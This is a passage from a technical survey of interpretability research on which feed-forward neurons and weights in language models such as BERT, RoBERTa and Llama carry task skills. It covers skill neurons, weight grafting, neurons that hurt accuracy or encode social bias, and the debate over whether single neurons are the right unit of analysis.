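| Neurons selected with | Film sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88% | 84% |
| News stories | 87% | 85% |
| Random selection | 82% | 79% |

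Each half beats random selection by six points on its own task and by five points on the other task. In this example, the ranking mostly finds neurons that both tasks depend on.

The BERT comparison did not test whether scores from another task would work as well as the task's own. The T5 experiment did, and scores from a related task worked equally well. Siam and colleagues found more specialisation in their test on distractor text, but they used a score designed to detect it.

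### Skill neurons

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* tests necessity and specificity more directly. The researchers used RoBERTa-base and seven datasets: three on sentiment, two on inference between texts and two on topics. They turned each FFN neuron into a tiny classifier:

1. Train a prompt of 127 vectors for the task.
2. At each prompt vector, average the neuron's activation over the training texts. This average is the baseline.
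3. On a new text, count an activation above the baseline as a vote for one label and an activation below it as a vote for the other.
4. Measure the share of correct votes on the validation set.

If a neuron votes correctly on only 12% of the texts, reversing its votes gives 88%, so its predictivity is 0.88. In general,

predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy).

For each neuron, the researchers took the highest predictivity across the 127 prompt vectors and averaged it over five separately trained prompts. The skill neurons are those with the highest averages.

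The best single neuron reached 91.6% on SST-2 and 92.0% on IMDB, about the same as the whole prompt-tuned model (91.8% and 91.6%). However, the prompt vectors receive information from the entire review through attention, so a neuron in a late layer may only reflect a classification that earlier layers have already computed.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the neurons' activations. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further when they disturbed neurons in order of predictivity than in random order. But when they ranked neurons by a "selectivity index" from earlier research on image networks, disturbing the top ones lowered accuracy no more than disturbing random ones.

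The neurons are also partly specific to a type of task. Neuron rankings correlated more strongly between similar tasks, especially in the later layers. Accuracy on tweet sentiment fell much more when the researchers disturbed the top neurons for the sentiment tasks SST-2 or IMDB than when they disturbed the top neurons for inference or topic tasks. They summarise the effects across all pairs of tasks on a relative scale, which shows which task's neurons matter most but not how many points accuracy falls when those neurons are disturbed.

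Skill neurons don't seem to depend on the answer words, so the answer words probably don't explain the transfer between tasks in T5. Prompts trained with random words as labels gave similar neuron rankings, with an average correlation of 0.87.

### Do skill neurons come from pretraining?

Because a tuned prompt can change a neuron's activations, the researchers also looked for predictive neurons without tuning the prompt. Their prompts were either random vectors or ordinary words, and they compared the results with those from a RoBERTa with random weights.

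| Task | Guessing | Random weights, random prompt | Pretrained, random prompt | Pretrained, written prompt | Pretrained, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 92.0% |
| AG News (business or sport) | 50.0% | 62.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| MNLI (three labels) | 33.3% | 32.2% | 39.8% | 40.5% | 74.7% |

For sentiment and topics, much of the neurons' ability to distinguish the classes is already present before any tuning. For MNLI, the best neurons are only slightly better than guessing until the prompt is trained, so the evidence that this ability comes from pretraining is weaker.

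The same neurons mattered in the BitFit test and in models with adapters, which are small trainable layers added between the frozen ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that even fine-tuning, which changes the weights, reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

### Deleting a neuron or fixing it at its average

A much smaller set can be enough if the other neurons are held constant. In the top nine layers of RoBERTa, the skill-neuron researchers left only 2% of the FFN neurons active, about 61 per layer. They fixed the rest at their average activations and merged these constants into the biases. With prompt tuning, the smaller model reached 89.3% accuracy on SST-2, a loss of 2.5 points, and 87.6% on IMDB, a loss of 4 points.

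The BERT comparison deletes neurons by setting them to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.1 on positive reviews and 1.9 on negative ones. Fixing it at 2.0 would remove only the difference between the reviews, but setting it to zero also removes a steady contribution that later layers may rely on. Some neurons in BERT's retained half may therefore have been selected for this steady contribution, even though they carry no information about whether a review is positive.

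The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because RoBERTa's first three layers stayed intact. Still, the result suggests that far fewer than half of the neurons in the later layers need to vary from one review to the next.

A task can also contain several skills. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model by correlating each neuron's activation on a tuned prompt with any chosen measure. For multiple-choice arithmetic, they used the model's error on each question. The ten questions with the lowest activations of one neuron were all multiplications answerable from the last digit alone. Such a neuron belongs to a shortcut and would not help on questions where the wrong options end in the same digit as the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether changing such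 neurons changes the model's answers, leaving that to later work.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, object that a neuron's activation depends on the input and on a large number of other parameters. They looked for the skill in individual weights instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a task, then copied a few of the new weights into the original pretrained model. They call this grafting:

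grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × pretrained weight,

where m is 1 for the weights they copy and 0 for all the others. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, the grafted model has 0.58 when m = 1 and 0.50 when m = 0.

To choose m for every weight, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. They then let each m vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and adjusted these values for 100 steps to reduce the error on the task. This worked much better than just copying the weights that had changed most. The final set contained at most 0.01% of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500 weights.

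| Task | Fine-tuned model | Grafted model | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| AG News | 92.7% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| QNLI | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 81.8% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

These 8,500 weights hold most of what fine-tuning added, but not the whole ability to judge sentiment, because the grafted model also keeps the pretrained values of all its other weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, as pruning does, the model failed even if they kept 90% of the parameters. A claim about where a skill lies therefore depends on what happens to the rest of the model. Grafting doesn't work on the prompt-tuned BERT, because its weights never changed.

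Grafting allows a real swap test. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together and found a separate set of weights for each dataset. The sets overlapped very little, though somewhat more for similar tasks. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of specificity, because two random sets of this size (8,500 out of 85 million weights) would share only about one weight. Even an overlap of 1% would be far above chance.

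The effects on accuracy are more informative. Grafting the weights for one task improved accuracy on that task and a few similar ones, but not on the others. Combining the sets of weights for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the gain from fine-tuning on those tasks, and again helped little on other tasks. Some transfers went in only one direction. The weights for MRPC helped with QQP, which also tests whether two texts mean the same thing, but not the reverse.

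The result also depends on how the model was trained. The small sets existed after fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not after fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative. Adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights brought them back. Two models can evidently learn the same task while spreading the weight changes very differently.

### Neurons that push towards the wrong answer

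A neuron can matter to a task by making the model worse at it. The absolute attribution score in *Skeleton* can't distinguish such a neuron from a useful one, as three invented neurons show:

| | Attribution to the correct label | Attribution to the wrong label | Absolute score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful neuron | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Harmful neuron | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
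| General neuron | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

All three have the same absolute score, so they would tie in the BERT ranking. The general neuron raises both label words equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

The last column uses the score from the same group's study of bias neurons, in which Yang and colleagues set out to find the harmful kind:

bias score = attribution to the likeliest wrong answer − max(0, attribution to the correct answer).

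They subtract the second term because producing even a wrong answer takes some general skill in understanding the instruction. Negative attributions to the correct answer count as zero.

Deleting the neurons with the highest bias scores improved accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of four models and six datasets, without retraining. Three of the datasets come from BBQ, which tests for social prejudice. In one example, the text doesn't reveal which group uses drugs, so the correct answer is that one can't tell, but a model may answer "poor people". On the BBQ questions about age, the accuracy of Flan-T5-base rose from 43.60% to 60.32%. The only decrease was 0.13 points, for a larger Flan-T5 on QNLI.

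So some neurons strongly influence a task by making the model worse at it. The retained half of BERT's neurons may include an unknown number of these. A new prompt could compensate for a neuron that always favours the same label, but not easily for one that pushes the model toward the wrong label on particular reviews. Counting the retained neurons whose signed attribution is negative would give a first estimate of how many harmful neurons there are.

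Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, searched for both kinds at once. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2-7B on four tasks: recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, sentiment, and common-sense questions. They shuffled each question's four options to make three versions, so that a lucky guess at one letter would count for less. They scored neurons by integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. This removes the general neurons in the table, because raising all four options equally doesn't change the relative probability.

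They then discarded any neuron that ranked among the most helpful on one example and among the most harmful on another, whereas the absolute score in *Skeleton* ranks such neurons highly. They selected the 100 most helpful and the 100 most harmful of the remaining neurons, and zeroed or doubled the activations of up to 100 at a time. The figures are changes in Llama-2-7B's accuracy relative to its original accuracy, averaged across the four tasks.

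| Neurons changed | Intended to harm | Intended to help |
|---|---|---|
| Good neurons only | −42.1% | +14.3% |
| Bad neurons only | −44.6% | +10.8% |
| A mixture of both | −51.4% | +16.7% |

Setting bad neurons to zero, as pruning does, was enough to improve accuracy. The comparison unfairly favors the mixture, however, because Li and colleagues tried every ratio from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best. The mixture could therefore never do worse than either kind alone. Neurons selected by high activation had almost no effect in either direction, in line with most of the earlier experiments.

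Some of the selected neurons were common to all four tasks, and changing them affected every task. With these excluded, interventions meant to harm a task mostly affected only that task. Interventions meant to help were less specific and sometimes improved other tasks too. Some neurons helped one task and hindered another, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only in relation to a particular task.

### Is a single neuron the right unit?

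Scoring neurons one at a time makes most sense if each neuron has one function. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several concepts. If this is right, deleting a neuron removes parts of several concepts at once, and combinations of neurons are better units. Researchers look for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

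Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) rejected this explanation. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit that first introduced superposition, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Re-examination showed that no later neuron used that combination, so the network was not storing a car feature there. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron whose poles each have one job could still have two jobs. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how weak an activation is included and what is considered a single job.

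Other recent studies also support using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that FFN neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

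But a neuron with one function doesn't necessarily belong to one task. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when a question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when an otherwise unrelated question asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron in BERT that detects negation could likewise help process film reviews, news stories and legal texts. So even if Cammarata's estimate is right, it doesn't show that the neurons selected for sentiment are specific to sentiment.

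The studies also measure sparsity separately for each token, whereas pruning deletes a neuron for all tokens. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This model sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts, and the 92.2% is a share of the neurons in those experts. If every token needed its own random 8% of the neurons, ten tokens would together need 57% of them, and 20 tokens would need 81%. A model can therefore use few neurons for each token and still need most of them for a whole review.

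inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons at a time, yet explaining a single prediction involves more of them. The post does not test the 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean and not how many a token needs.

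None of these measurements was made on BERT, and they apply to only some of the neurons in the BERT comparison. The 2026 studies define a neuron as a unit in the middle of the FFN, after the nonlinear function. A fifth of the candidate neurons in BERT are instead outputs of the FFN's second matrix, and each of these can combine many unrelated contributions even if every intermediate neuron has a single role.
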